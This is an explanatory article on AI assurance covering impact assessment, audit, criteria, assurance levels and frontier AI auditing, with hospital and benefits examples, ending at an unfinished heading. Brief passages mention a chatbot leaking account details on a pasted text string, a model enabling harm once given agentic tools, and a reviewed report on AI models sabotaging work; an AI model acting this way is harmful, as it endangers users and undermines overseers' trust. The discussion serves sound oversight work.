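# Assurance of AI safety, security and reliability through impact assessment and audit

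## What assurance means and where impact assessment and audit come from

Assurance is the work of giving people good reason to believe a claim that they cannot easily check for themselves. In artificial intelligence (AI), the claim is usually that a system is safe, secure or reliable enough for a particular use, and the people who need convincing are those who buy, regulate or insure the system or live with its decisions. Assurance draws on two older practices. Impact assessment is a structured study, made before a decision, of whom a project may affect, how badly, and what would reduce the harm. Audit is a systematic examination of records, practices and systems against criteria, ending in a stated conclusion. Governments developed impact assessment for dams, roads and other public works from 1970 onwards, and accountants developed audit for company books. In the late 2010s, researchers,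 companies and public bodies began to adapt both to AI.

### Definitions of assurance

The shortest definition of assurance comes from software engineering. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), the current edition of a common vocabulary kept by three international standards bodies, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". On this view, the statement that a system "has assurance" is incomplete unless it specifies the claim. The reasoning behind the definition is that people want grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, especially when it is complex or new or, like software, belongs to a technology with a history of problems. The more they depend on the system, the stronger the grounds they want.

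Accountants providing assurance on subjects other than past financial statements work from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The standard defines an assurance engagement as a piece of work in which a practitioner gathers enough evidence of good enough quality to express a conclusion meant to raise other people's confidence in the result of measuring something against criteria.

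The two definitions differ in ways that matter for AI. A developer with sound evidence and a sound argument has assurance in the engineers' sense even if no outsider ever sees either. It does not have assurance in the accountants' sense, because the party responsible for the subject cannot be the report's only intended user. The engineers' definition also covers the future, through the phrase "or will be achieved", whereas IAASB limits a conclusion about a process to the period examined and excludes any conclusion about whether the process will keep working. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, warns that changes to a model, to the software around it or to users' behaviour can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

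Government definitions borrow from both professions. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) describes AI assurance as the product of practices that can provide justified confidence that a system "operates in context in a trustworthy fashion and as claimed". Because the system must work "in context", laboratory results alone are not enough. Because it must also be "trustworthy", its maker cannot meet the definition just by claiming very little and delivering it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) treats assurance as a process of measuring, evaluating and communicating, which gives communication unusual weight.

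*The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), written for the US research organisation MITRE, uses the term more loosely. It defines AI assurance as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life. This definition leaves out the claim and adds managing the risk, which is normally the developer's job. It suits a team trying to improve its own system, but is less help to an outsider deciding whether to rely on one, because a team can follow such a process faithfully without giving the outsider any statement that could turn out to be false.

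Assurance depends on trust being justified. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, separates trust from trustworthiness. People run risks they have not noticed when they trust a system that does not deserve it, and they miss out on the benefits of a trustworthy system when they distrust it. An assessor therefore has to find out whether a system merits trust and then explain the findings in terms that buyers and others can use.

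### The parts of an assurance engagement

CDEI took its model of an assurance engagement from accountancy: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. For a hospital considering a program that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays, the parts might look like this.

| Part | What it is | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Whoever answers for the thing under examination | The company that makes the program |
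| Assessor | Whoever gathers the evidence and reaches the conclusion (the accountants' "practitioner") | An outside testing firm |
| User | Anyone the assessor expects to rely on the report | The hospital's managers and the regulator |
| Subject matter | Something identifiable that different people could measure consistently | The program's performance on the hospital's own scans |
| Criteria | The standard, rule or threshold for judging it | No more than 5 in 100 confirmed tumours missed, in any age group |
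| Evidence | Information that bears on whether the subject meets the criteria | Results on past scans, error logs, interviews with radiologists |
| Report | A written conclusion and its basis | Whether the program met the threshold, for which version and on which dates |

Either the company or the assessor may test the program. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, the company tests its own program and the assessor examines the result. In a direct engagement, the assessor runs the test. A buyer should find out which took place, because a company that designs its own test also chooses which cases to include.

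Assessing the same thing against different criteria can give different results. IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one firm might measure by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. Vague expectations do not qualify as criteria. Gathering more evidence may not make up for its poor quality. An assessor's direct observations are generally more reliable than what staff report, and a record written at the time is more reliable than a later recollection.

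Assurance differs from related services in that the practitioner must reach a conclusion. A consultant gives advice, and a practitioner who carries out procedures agreed with the client reports the findings and leaves the client to interpret them. An assurance conclusion is given at one of two levels of confidence, limited or reasonable. Even reasonable assurance, the higher level, falls short of certainty, because assessors test samples, controls have inherent limits, and most evidence supports a conclusion without proving it.

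### Safety, security and reliability

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment when the system is in use. ISO/IEC/IEEE define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, so two competent assessors can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a system is safe. A safe system can also be unreliable, such as a warehouse robot that never hurts anyone but stops thirty times a shift because its camera keeps losing sight of floor markings.

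Security is resistance to people who try to steal, tamper with or misuse the system. It differs from safety and reliability because it involves an adversary. A program can be secure but unsafe. For example, a program that calculates drug doses would be both if it ran on a machine no intruder could reach but used a formula that ignored the patient's kidney function.

Reliability is the probability that a system does its required task under stated conditions for a stated time or number of uses. A bank's chatbot might answer ordinary customers correctly for a year and yet reveal account details to anyone who pastes in a certain string of text. Its measured reliability would still be high, because ordinary customers never type that string.

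Safety, security and reliability overlap but are distinct. Engineers sometimes group them under dependability, the ability to perform as and when required. ISO/IEC/IEEE note that failures often, but not always, lead to dangerous conditions, and they define an attack as a malicious act that can set off the same chain of fault and failure as an accident. Ward and colleagues sorted the contents of about fifty assurance documents into 11 categories and 66 specific needs. They gave "safe" and "secure" their own categories and placed "reliable" under several categories, including "safe". They add that the goals of assurance can conflict. An engineer who makes the warehouse robot less ready to stop, for example, will improve its reliability but may compromise its safety.

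### Projects, products and systems

The object of assurance changes over the life of a technology. A project is a decision to build, buy or deploy something, so assurance about it has to rely on forecasts. A product is what a supplier sells, and an assessor can examine it before it reaches a particular customer. A system is what runs in its setting. ISO/IEC/IEEE define a complete system as including the equipment, facilities, documentation and personnel it needs to operate in its intended environment.

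In the hospital, the project is the plan to let the software replace one of the two radiologists who now read each scan. The product is version 4 of the software. The system is version 4 together with the hospital's ageing scanner, its night staff and their habit of trusting the software's output. The hospital can learn little about the plan, and only some of what it needs to know about the night shift, from good evidence about the product.

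Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a part as if it were the whole. They argue that risk at a leading AI company comes from its digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices acting together, and that harm can come from a model the company never releases. If so, rigorous tests of a model in isolation cannot show whether the company is safe. For such companies, they propose that assurance cover the organisation itself as well as what it plans, sells and runs.

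### From environmental law to algorithmic impact assessment

Impact assessment began with the US National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress passed in 1969 and the president signed on 1 January 1970. The act required federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before major projects. Ayling and Chapman (2021) trace the later history in *Putting AI ethics to work*. Other countries passed similar laws, and the practice grew to include public consultation and outside review. From 1972 to 1995, the US Office of Technology Assessment tried to warn policy-makers early about the side effects of new technologies, and the Netherlands and Denmark opened the same kind of study to lay people, journalists and trade unions.

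Social impact assessment developed in the 1990s after critics complained that environmental studies counted physical and economic effects but ignored communities. It remains uncommon, partly because social change is hard to predict and measure and partly because the law behind it is weak. Privacy impact assessment, modelled on the environmental kind, emerged in the mid-1990s. The UK's data protection regulator had published a handbook by 2007, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation later wrote a version of the method into law. The Danish Institute for Human Rights published guidance on assessing effects on human rights in 2016.

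Impact assessment was later extended to algorithms. Canada's government requires its departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems. In 2021, CDEI described it as a questionnaire with 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation, with the score determining the system's impact level. As impact assessment spread from dams to data, forms seem to have partly replaced public hearings. Even in environmental practice, where the law requires public involvement, Ayling and Chapman found no clear agreement on what participation means.

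### From company accounts to audits of AI

Audit developed as a way to check financial statements. An auditor checks a company's accounts for material fraud or error against accounting rules that most countries have adopted into law. Regulators extended the method to tax and data protection, and safety engineers developed their own forms of it for aviation and nuclear power. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) made outside audits the way for organisations to get certified for how they manage quality, the environment and information security.

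All these audits require records of decisions, tests and changes, because without them an auditor has nothing to examine. Ayling and Chapman repeat an earlier complaint that AI developers often kept no traceable log of how they had defined, designed and built their systems.

CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) traces the bias audit, in which a tester feeds inputs to a system and compares the outputs, to social science experiments on discrimination. Researchers sent employers two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and compared the replies. Unlike a financial auditor, such a tester can work from outside the company without its records. Both traditions now use the word "audit", so it can mean either in an audit report.

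For the most capable AI models, Brundage and colleagues lean towards auditing as accountants practise it. In what they call frontier AI auditing, a third party with deep access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. They use four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence such an audit gives.

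Sources disagree about where audit ends and assurance begins. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) reserve "audit" for a check on outcomes that is usually punitive and made after deployment. They use "assurance" for a constructive examination of both process and outcomes throughout a system's life. They attribute this distinction to business accounting, but it fits the accountants' own rules poorly, since IAASB counts audits of financial statements as assurance engagements, a category that also includes examinations of processes. NTIA also treats audits as an assurance tool and reserves "audit" for independent evaluations. Kim and colleagues accept that audit is a major element of assurance, so the disagreement is mostly about tone. Their point that a check on outputs alone misses how an organisation arrived at them holds under either term.

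### What AI ethics tools left out

To examine how much AI ethics tools had taken from older practices of impact assessment and audit, Ayling and Chapman collected 169 documents on AI ethics published between 2016 and 2020. They discarded those that offered principles without a means of applying them, which left 39 practical tools. They classed 16 as impact assessments, 16 as audits and 7 as technical or design tools, and coded each against features they had drawn from the older practices.

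All 16 impact assessments used a checklist or questionnaire, and ten included a risk assessment. Other methods inherited from earlier forms of impact assessment were less common. Five provided for participation by affected people, one called for an expert committee, and one called for a baseline study, which records conditions before the project so that change can be measured later. None included a life-cycle assessment, which would have covered energy and materials, and none measured change afterwards.

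The people involved were also a narrow group. Developers, delivery managers and quality staff applied the tools and senior managers read the results, while users and marginalised groups had little involvement. Nearly all the tools were for self-assessment. Only those from the engineering body IEEE required outside verification, and two public registers offered open publication. No law required the use of any of the tools.

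These counts are uncertain because a small team did the coding, and the documents used "audit" and "impact assessment" so loosely that classifying them took judgement. The comparison also assumes that the older practices work, but the study's own history gives reasons to doubt this, such as the uncertainty over what participation is. The study shows that AI tools dropped certain features, but it doesn't show that systems turned out worse as a result.

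The finding about law is dated now that the EU has enacted its AI Act, but the other gaps have narrowed less. Kim and colleagues' 2026 survey of the field still found that few evaluation methods cover both process and outcomes or have evidence that they work in practice. They also cite research that found end users were an afterthought in existing tools. Third-party assessment has grown, but Brundage and colleagues report that most such assessments of leading AI systems rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

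### Compliance assurance and risk assurance

Some of the confusion over names hides confusion over purposes. CDEI tried to clear this up in April 2021 by sorting methods into two groups. Compliance assurance checks whether a system meets an existing standard. It includes business and compliance audit, certification, accreditation and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system satisfies a requirement). Risk assurance starts from an open question about how a system works and what could go wrong. It includes impact assessment, bias audit, evaluation of effects after launch, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave.

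Compliance assurance depends on independent third parties to set the standard and check against it, and outsiders can compare the results. Risk assurance depends on judgement and knowledge of the setting. Outsiders may contribute expertise, but CDEI did not think their independence essential. Choosing a method from the wrong family causes problems. An organisation that uses an impact assessment to show that it meets a common standard takes on a long and burdensome exercise where a short check would do. A compliance audit is a poor way to find unforeseen harms, because the auditor looks for departures from existing rules.

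Risk assurance may not qualify as assurance. The UK government has since said that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and accountants similarly insist on suitable criteria. By that test, an impact assessment is not itself an assurance engagement, but it can supply evidence for one or be its subject. CDEI observed that an assessor can give assurance about the process behind an impact assessment and about the measures that resulted from it.

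This is also why each tradition needs the other. Compliance checks are only as good as the rules, and in 2021 CDEI named the lack of commonly accepted standards as the main barrier to them. Good rules depend on someone studying what can go wrong. Impact assessments end in promises by an organisation that has an interest in going ahead. CDEI wanted developers to run their own red teaming and impact assessments and then have an outside body test that work, and it expected developers to do the internal work better if they knew it would be checked. Suppose the hospital's impact assessment shows that the X-ray program may miss tumours in younger patients, and the managers promise that a second radiologist will read every scan from a patient under forty. An auditor working from a general standard for medical software would have no reason to look for those second readings. Without an auditor, nobody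 outside the hospital would know whether they were still happening a year later.

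## Stating the claim, the criteria and the level of assurance

No auditor can check the statement "the system is safe", because it doesn't specify which system, who uses it, for what, or how much harm is acceptable. Before anyone gathers evidence, the developer, the assessor and the people who will rely on the report have to agree on the claim, the criteria for judging it, and how confident they need to be in the conclusion.

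### From "safe" to a claim that evidence can refute

The running example from here on is an invented hospital. It receives 500,000 patient messages a year through its website, and about 10,000 are urgent, meaning the patient needs care the same day. The hospital buys an AI system that reads every message and marks the urgent ones so that a nurse sees them first. The supplier claims the system misses fewer than 1 urgent message in 1,000.

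The claim has two readings. If the 1,000 are urgent messages, the system may miss fewer than 10 a year. If they are messages of any kind, it may miss almost 500. The hospital cares about the first reading, so it defines the miss rate as the share of urgent messages that the system fails to mark. It then settles the rest of the claim with the supplier.

| Question | Answer in the hospital's claim |
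|---|---|
| Which version? | Version 3.2, with the settings in force at launch |
| Which use? | Sorting messages from the hospital's website, while nurses still read every message by the end of the next working day |
| Which users? | Adult patients writing in English, and the nurses who work through the queue |
| Which harm? | A patient who needs care the same day waits because the system did not mark the message |
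| What threshold? | A miss rate below 1 in 1,000, where a message is urgent if at least two of three senior nurses judge it so without seeing the system's output |
| Over what period? | The first twelve months of use |

The claim no longer covers a parent writing about a sick child or a patient writing in Polish, and the hospital can see that it has no assurance about either. The threshold also implies that it is acceptable for nine patients to wait overnight. An assessor can check whether the system missed fewer than ten messages but cannot verify that judgement, which is for the hospital, its patients and its regulator to make.

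Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024) ask for much the same in *AI Assurance*, a process written for MITRE. Their assurance plan describes the expected uses and their scope. Every requirement in the plan must be testable, and the harms and their likelihood should be testable too. The plan also records which versions and settings the assurance depends on, and which changes to the system or its surroundings may mean repeating the assessment. For the hospital, such changes might include a new version of the model or a decision to accept messages from a phone app.

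Narrowing a claim too early can cause an assessment to miss problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, describes assessments that range from open exploration to the analysis of one harm against a defined metric (CDT, 2025). A defined standard can strongly motivate action, but broader investigation may show where the established measures fall short. For example, a hospital that looks only at the miss rate won't learn that patients have started to exaggerate their symptoms to be marked urgent.

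Claims about the most capable models are harder to state precisely. METR, a research organisation that evaluates leading AI models, examined one such claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic, a frontier developer, had argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic identified the models, described the harm (autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe) and set out which future models the claim would also cover. It did not quantify "very low", so METR had to assess an argument, whereas the hospital's assessor could compare a measurement with a threshold.

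### What makes criteria suitable

IAASB lists five characteristics of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. The hospital's criteria could fall short on any of them.

Relevant criteria help the report's users make a decision. Overall accuracy would not help the hospital, because only 2 in 100 messages are urgent, so a system that never marked anything would be 98% accurate. Complete criteria include everything that could reasonably affect the decision. The miss rate alone is incomplete, because a system that marked every message urgent would miss none of the urgent ones and still be useless. The hospital therefore also requires the system to mark no more than 5 in 100 non-urgent messages as urgent, which still allows up to 24,500 false alarms a year.

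Accountants call criteria reliable when different assessors working in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. Two nurses may well disagree about whether chest pain that started last week is urgent, so the hospital uses a panel of three, and it would be useful to check how often two panels agree. Criteria are neutral when they are free from bias. They would not be neutral if the supplier counted a message as urgent only when it contained words from the list used to build the system. Criteria should also be understandable, and a hospital manager can follow "fewer than 1 in 1,000" more easily than "sensitivity above 0.999 at the operating point".

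An assessor has to judge how much weight to give each characteristic in a given case, and criteria that suit a regulator may not suit the public. The intended users also need access to the criteria, or they cannot tell what a favourable conclusion means. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, adds that the suitability of criteria does not depend on the level of assurance, so a client cannot justify vague criteria by asking for a less demanding engagement.

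Respondents to an NTIA consultation disagreed over whether independent audits of AI are possible before there are agreed criteria for every aspect of a system. IAASB's standard lets a practitioner give assurance on some aspects of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for those, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. The hospital could get a conclusion on missed messages now, while leaving open whether the system treats patients with respect.

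### Standards, laws and company policies as criteria

Accountants presume that criteria are suitable if they are relevant to the users and come from law or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process. This presumption needs care in AI because the best-known standards describe how an organisation should manage its work but do not set a level of performance for the AI systems it builds.

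ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is the main example. According to NSF, a certification company, its clauses cover leadership, planning, operation, performance evaluation and improvement, and an annex lists controls for risks such as bias. Outside bodies can certify an organisation against the standard. The hospital's supplier could hold a certificate and still sell a system that misses 1 urgent message in 50. ICAEW considers ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, unsuitable as criteria until someone converts it into control objectives specific to the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar structure, so the same reasoning should apply. One objective for the supplier might be that a named manager reviews every missed urgent message within two working days and records the cause.

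The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is looser still. It is voluntary guidance in four parts (govern, map, measure and manage). CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* notes that organisations use it to assess themselves. Robbins and colleagues call it a high-level framework and argue that it needs a repeatable engineering process to supplement it. It can prompt the hospital to measure missed messages, but it sets no limit on how many are acceptable.

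Law carries more authority, but its wording may be too vague to audit against. ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same subject could both count as properly prepared under the law. If they could, management should write down how it has interpreted the law, and the practitioner should refer to both texts as the criteria. Illinois's new law on frontier AI, SB 315, seems likely to need this treatment. It requires an auditor to assess a developer's "internal controls" in detail, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Act does not otherwise define the term. Under ICAEW's approach, the developer would write some of the criteria it is audited against.

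A clear law can also be too narrow. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too limited to change employers' behaviour much.

### When a company writes its own rules

Several US states now rely on the developer's own safety policy. The law firm Akerman explains that California and New York require frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe or catastrophic risks but have no clear mechanism yet for checking that developers follow them. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this requirement relatively modest because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its published framework and does not evaluate the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its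 safeguards.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, points to two reasons for starting this way. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, and rules written too early could entrench ineffective policies. The approach leaves companies to design their risk practices and disclose their evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies say. An audit against a company's own policy can still reveal that the company has broken it, which outsiders often cannot discover any other way.

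An audit against a supplier's own promise cannot show that keeping the promise is enough. Suppose the supplier of a message system promises only to "review missed messages every quarter". The supplier would pass the audit even if the system missed hundreds of urgent messages, as long as the reviews took place. A competitor that promised a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 and achieved 1 in 900 would fail. The audit would rank the worse system above the better one, and both companies would learn to promise less.

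Companies may also leave out whole classes of harm. Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of seven leading developers with four categories of risk. The policies fully covered information security but only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. An auditor working only from those policies would have no basis for criticising the gaps.

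For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use regulations and industry best practice alongside the company's policies, and to be free to set their own metrics. Similarly, the IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users selected or helped select the criteria.

A review that weighs the evidence can find problems that a compliance check would miss if it only confirmed that a risk report had been published. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its assessment of a section on the automation of AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. A survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

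### Model, system or company

An assessor must also decide how much to examine. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The hospital's system includes the model, the website, the queue, the settings and the nurses. The supplier also has other products, internal tools, computers and managers. The hospital's claim is about the system, so testing the model alone cannot show whether the claim is true.

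Brundage and colleagues prefer to examine the whole company when auditing frontier developers, and they describe four ways a narrower audit can make an abstraction error.

Auditing only the best-behaved system has been called portfolio blindness. A developer may keep several versions of a model, some adapted for particular customers and some for internal use with wider permissions than the public product. A favourable finding about the flagship can be accurate and still mislead anyone who assumes it applies to the rest. Accountants see the same problem in sustainability reports, where a company may ask for assurance on its successful environmental programmes and leave out larger ones with worse results.

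Settings can also change after the audit, or differ from those in the test environment. The model may stay the same while staff change its standing instructions, its filters, the tools it can use or the rules for choosing which model handles a request. If the hospital's nurses complained about false alarms and a technician raised the score a message needs to count as urgent, the miss rate would rise even though version 3.2 was still running.

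A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe on its own. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat but enables harm once a developer connects it to software that lets it take many steps with outside tools. In the hospital, the model might mark a Saturday message correctly and the website might deliver it promptly, but to a queue that nobody staffs until Monday. Assessing the model alone can also make a system look riskier than it is, because strong controls around a worrying model can keep the risk low.

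The last error is guarding the wrong boundary. A company may protect its public service with logins and usage limits while leaving the stored model, or the computers that train it, comparatively exposed. Intruders who copy the model can run it without any of the public service's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and suspect there are many more cases.

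There is a strong case for looking at the whole company when one developer's decisions affect millions of people, but Brundage and colleagues admit that this is hard. A hospital has neither the money nor the legal power to inspect every project its supplier runs. It can keep its claim narrow, assess the whole system within that claim, and list what it has to take on trust about the supplier. An audit of one component of a frontier developer can be useful on similar terms, if the report states what would have to be true for the result to hold more widely.

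### Limited and reasonable assurance

Once the claim and criteria are fixed, the remaining choice is how sure the assessor needs to be. Accountants define two levels of assurance by engagement risk, the risk that a practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to a level that is acceptably low in the circumstances. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the result must still raise users' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than trivial. The IAASB's definitions don't set a percentage for either level.

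The wording of the conclusion depends on the level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the hospital's assessor might write, "In our opinion, the system's miss rate was below 1 in 1,000." With limited assurance, the assessor would write that nothing had come to light to suggest that the supplier's reported miss rate was materially wrong. The limited conclusion is weaker because the assessor has checked less, though a hurried reader could take the two to mean the same thing. For limited assurance, the assessor might question the supplier's staff and look for oddities in their test results. To give reasonable assurance, the assessor might also have nurses reread a large sample of messages and trace each one through the hospital's logs.

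The level of assurance describes how confident the assessor is and does not change the threshold the system must meet. An assessor can have reasonable assurance that a system does not meet the threshold. A client also cannot move to a lower level because evidence is missing. If the hospital had deleted three months of logs, the gap would not justify changing a reasonable assurance engagement into a limited one under IAASB's standard.

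### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. Each level includes the access provided at the levels below it. The last column gives their January 2026 estimate of when auditors could work at that level.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some filters on or off; some non-public information; the company's written statements | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red teaming; document review; interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
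| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive red teaming; matching the audited model to the one in use; comparing decisions with policy | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of every model; training data; detailed records of computer use; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; searches for undisclosed training; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with significant investment |
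| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several independently chosen audit teams | Verification of hardware, including destructive tests of samples; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the verification methods themselves | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with significant investment |

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents, but they may miss capabilities that take skill to draw out. A typical conclusion would be that auditors found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence. They can detect sloppy practice and cherry-picked results, provided the areas they sample are representative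 and the company is not actively deceiving them.

AAL-3 is meant to expose most concealment. Auditors could state, for example, that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. They would still depend on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. At AAL-4, auditors instead assume that the company is well resourced and takes every chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took this idea from the verification of arms control treaties, and they suggest that such audits might one day support an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

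They estimate that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and either of the top levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. They think every frontier developer should undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the most advanced should aim for AAL-2 soon.

### What the scale adds and whether its top levels are attainable

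The scale's main advantage over the accountants' two levels is that it shows how much honesty auditors assume in each audit. An insurer reading an AAL-2 report knows that the auditors could have missed a determined fraud, and can price the policy accordingly. However, the vocabulary shared with accounting may mislead. AAL-1 is labelled "limited assurance", although Brundage and colleagues concede that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

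A single number also combines things that can vary separately. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an online essay, makes the general point that people use one name for many different activities. An audit team with a full view of every model for three weeks would match AAL-3 on access and AAL-1 on duration. Breadth and confidence can also vary separately, since an assessor could be very sure about one narrow claim, such as the hospital's miss rate, and know almost nothing about the company behind the system. A report that gives an AAL should therefore also state the claim, the access and the length of the work.

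Practice has moved beyond short tests of single models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses risks from internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its earlier work, and it ran a second round from August to October. These exercises have some of the breadth of AAL-2, but METR said the first had no established template, and the companies took part voluntarily.

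Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote. Some of the difficulty with AAL-3 is a matter of will, since a company could open its records and meetings to auditors tomorrow, and someone else could pay them. The technical requirements are harder to meet. Auditors would need computing records reliable enough to reveal a hidden training run, and ways of studying a model's internal workings thorough enough to support a conclusion. Meanwhile, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A first AAL-3 engagement could plausibly begin in 2027, but building the required record of continuous monitoring would take years. Late 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-4, which would also require trustworthy hardware checks across entire data centres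 and probably the help of governments.

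## Carrying out an impact assessment before a system is used

The hospital could set a threshold for missed messages only because someone had worked out what happens to a patient whose message waits overnight. In an impact assessment, an organisation works out such consequences in a structured way, early enough to change or drop its plan.

Suppose a government department pays a benefit to people who are too ill to work. It receives 80,000 applications a year, and applicants wait an average of nine weeks for an answer. The department plans to use a model that approves the clearest applications at once and sends the rest to officers, who approve or refuse them.

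### Deciding what to assess

Screening determines whether a project needs an assessment and produces a record of the decision and the reasons for it. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* include two lists for this purpose, one of systems that always need an assessment and one of systems that don't.

Screening often fails because a team describes its system as only helping staff. The department could argue that its model never refuses anyone, although the people it sends to officers will wait longer than the people it approves. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* rules out this argument by covering systems that support a decision as well as those that make one. Disputes over how to describe such systems continue. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026)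 describes one over Chinook, a tool that condenses Canadian visa files into simplified views. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is a spreadsheet tool that makes no decisions, while lawyers worry that officers sometimes rely on the condensed view without reading the full application.

Scoping sets which parts of the process, which people and what period the assessment will cover. The most common mistake is to assess only the software. Officers who see only difficult applications may grow more suspicious of applicants, and appeals may rise as a result. An assessment of the software alone would miss both effects.

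The team then describes the present situation, or baseline: how long applicants wait, how often officers make mistakes, and whom they refuse. The Canadian government's form requires a department to state its current performance and whether it has considered alternatives without automation. Teams often skip the baseline, and Ayling and Chapman found that tools for assessing AI rarely required one. Without a baseline, the department could not tell a year later whether the model or the hiring of forty more officers had shortened the waits.

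### Working out who could be harmed and how badly

Assessors next list the affected groups and how each could be harmed. The department's list would include applicants, their families, the doctors who write supporting letters, and the officers whose work will change. Such lists tend to omit people who are missing from the data. The department has records on everyone who applies but none on people too ill to fill in the form, so it can easily forget them.

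For each harm, the team rates severity and likelihood. Severity depends on how bad the harm is, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. Likelihood is harder to judge before launch, but a rough calculation is better than a word such as "unlikely". If 50,000 of the 80,000 applications are clear approvals and the model fails to recognise 3% of them, 1,500 people a year will wait for an officer unnecessarily.

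Many organisations rate the severity and likelihood of each harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. This can hide the worst outcomes. An eviction after a late payment might score 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, while a needless request for a document might score 1 and 5. Both come to 5, although the eviction is much worse for the applicant. It is safer to set a separate limit on severe harms, however rare they seem. Engineers go further and use hazard analysis to trace the chain of events behind each harm.

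### Choosing mitigations and consulting people

A useful list of mitigations gives each measure an owner, a date and a way of checking that it happened. An entry that reads only "human oversight" lacks all three. The department might instead promise that when the model does not approve an application, an officer will review it within five working days, and that the head of operations will report each month the share of reviews that missed the deadline.

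Consultation should produce a record of who raised which concern and what the department changed in response. Consultation fails when it happens after the contract is signed, or when the department hears only from other officials. A patients' group may be the developers' only way of learning that people with fluctuating conditions often send in medical letters that contradict each other, which the model could treat as a reason for doubt.

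### Deciding, publishing and following up

A named official then decides whether to go ahead, change the plan or stop, and gives reasons. This decision has little effect if the organisation has already committed itself to going ahead. The Scottish Government's literature review, *Impact assessment in governments*, found several studies critical of assessments done after the key policy choices, although few studies recorded when the assessments took place. It also cites research in which some health impact assessments were not finished in time for their findings to reach the decision-makers.

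Publishing the assessment lets outsiders test its reasoning, provided it includes the reasons for its ratings. Follow-up compares the forecast with what happened. The department would check whether about 1,500 people waited unnecessarily and whether officers met the five-day deadline. Follow-up is easy to neglect because by then the project team has usually moved on and its budget is no longer available.

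### A worked score with Canada's tool

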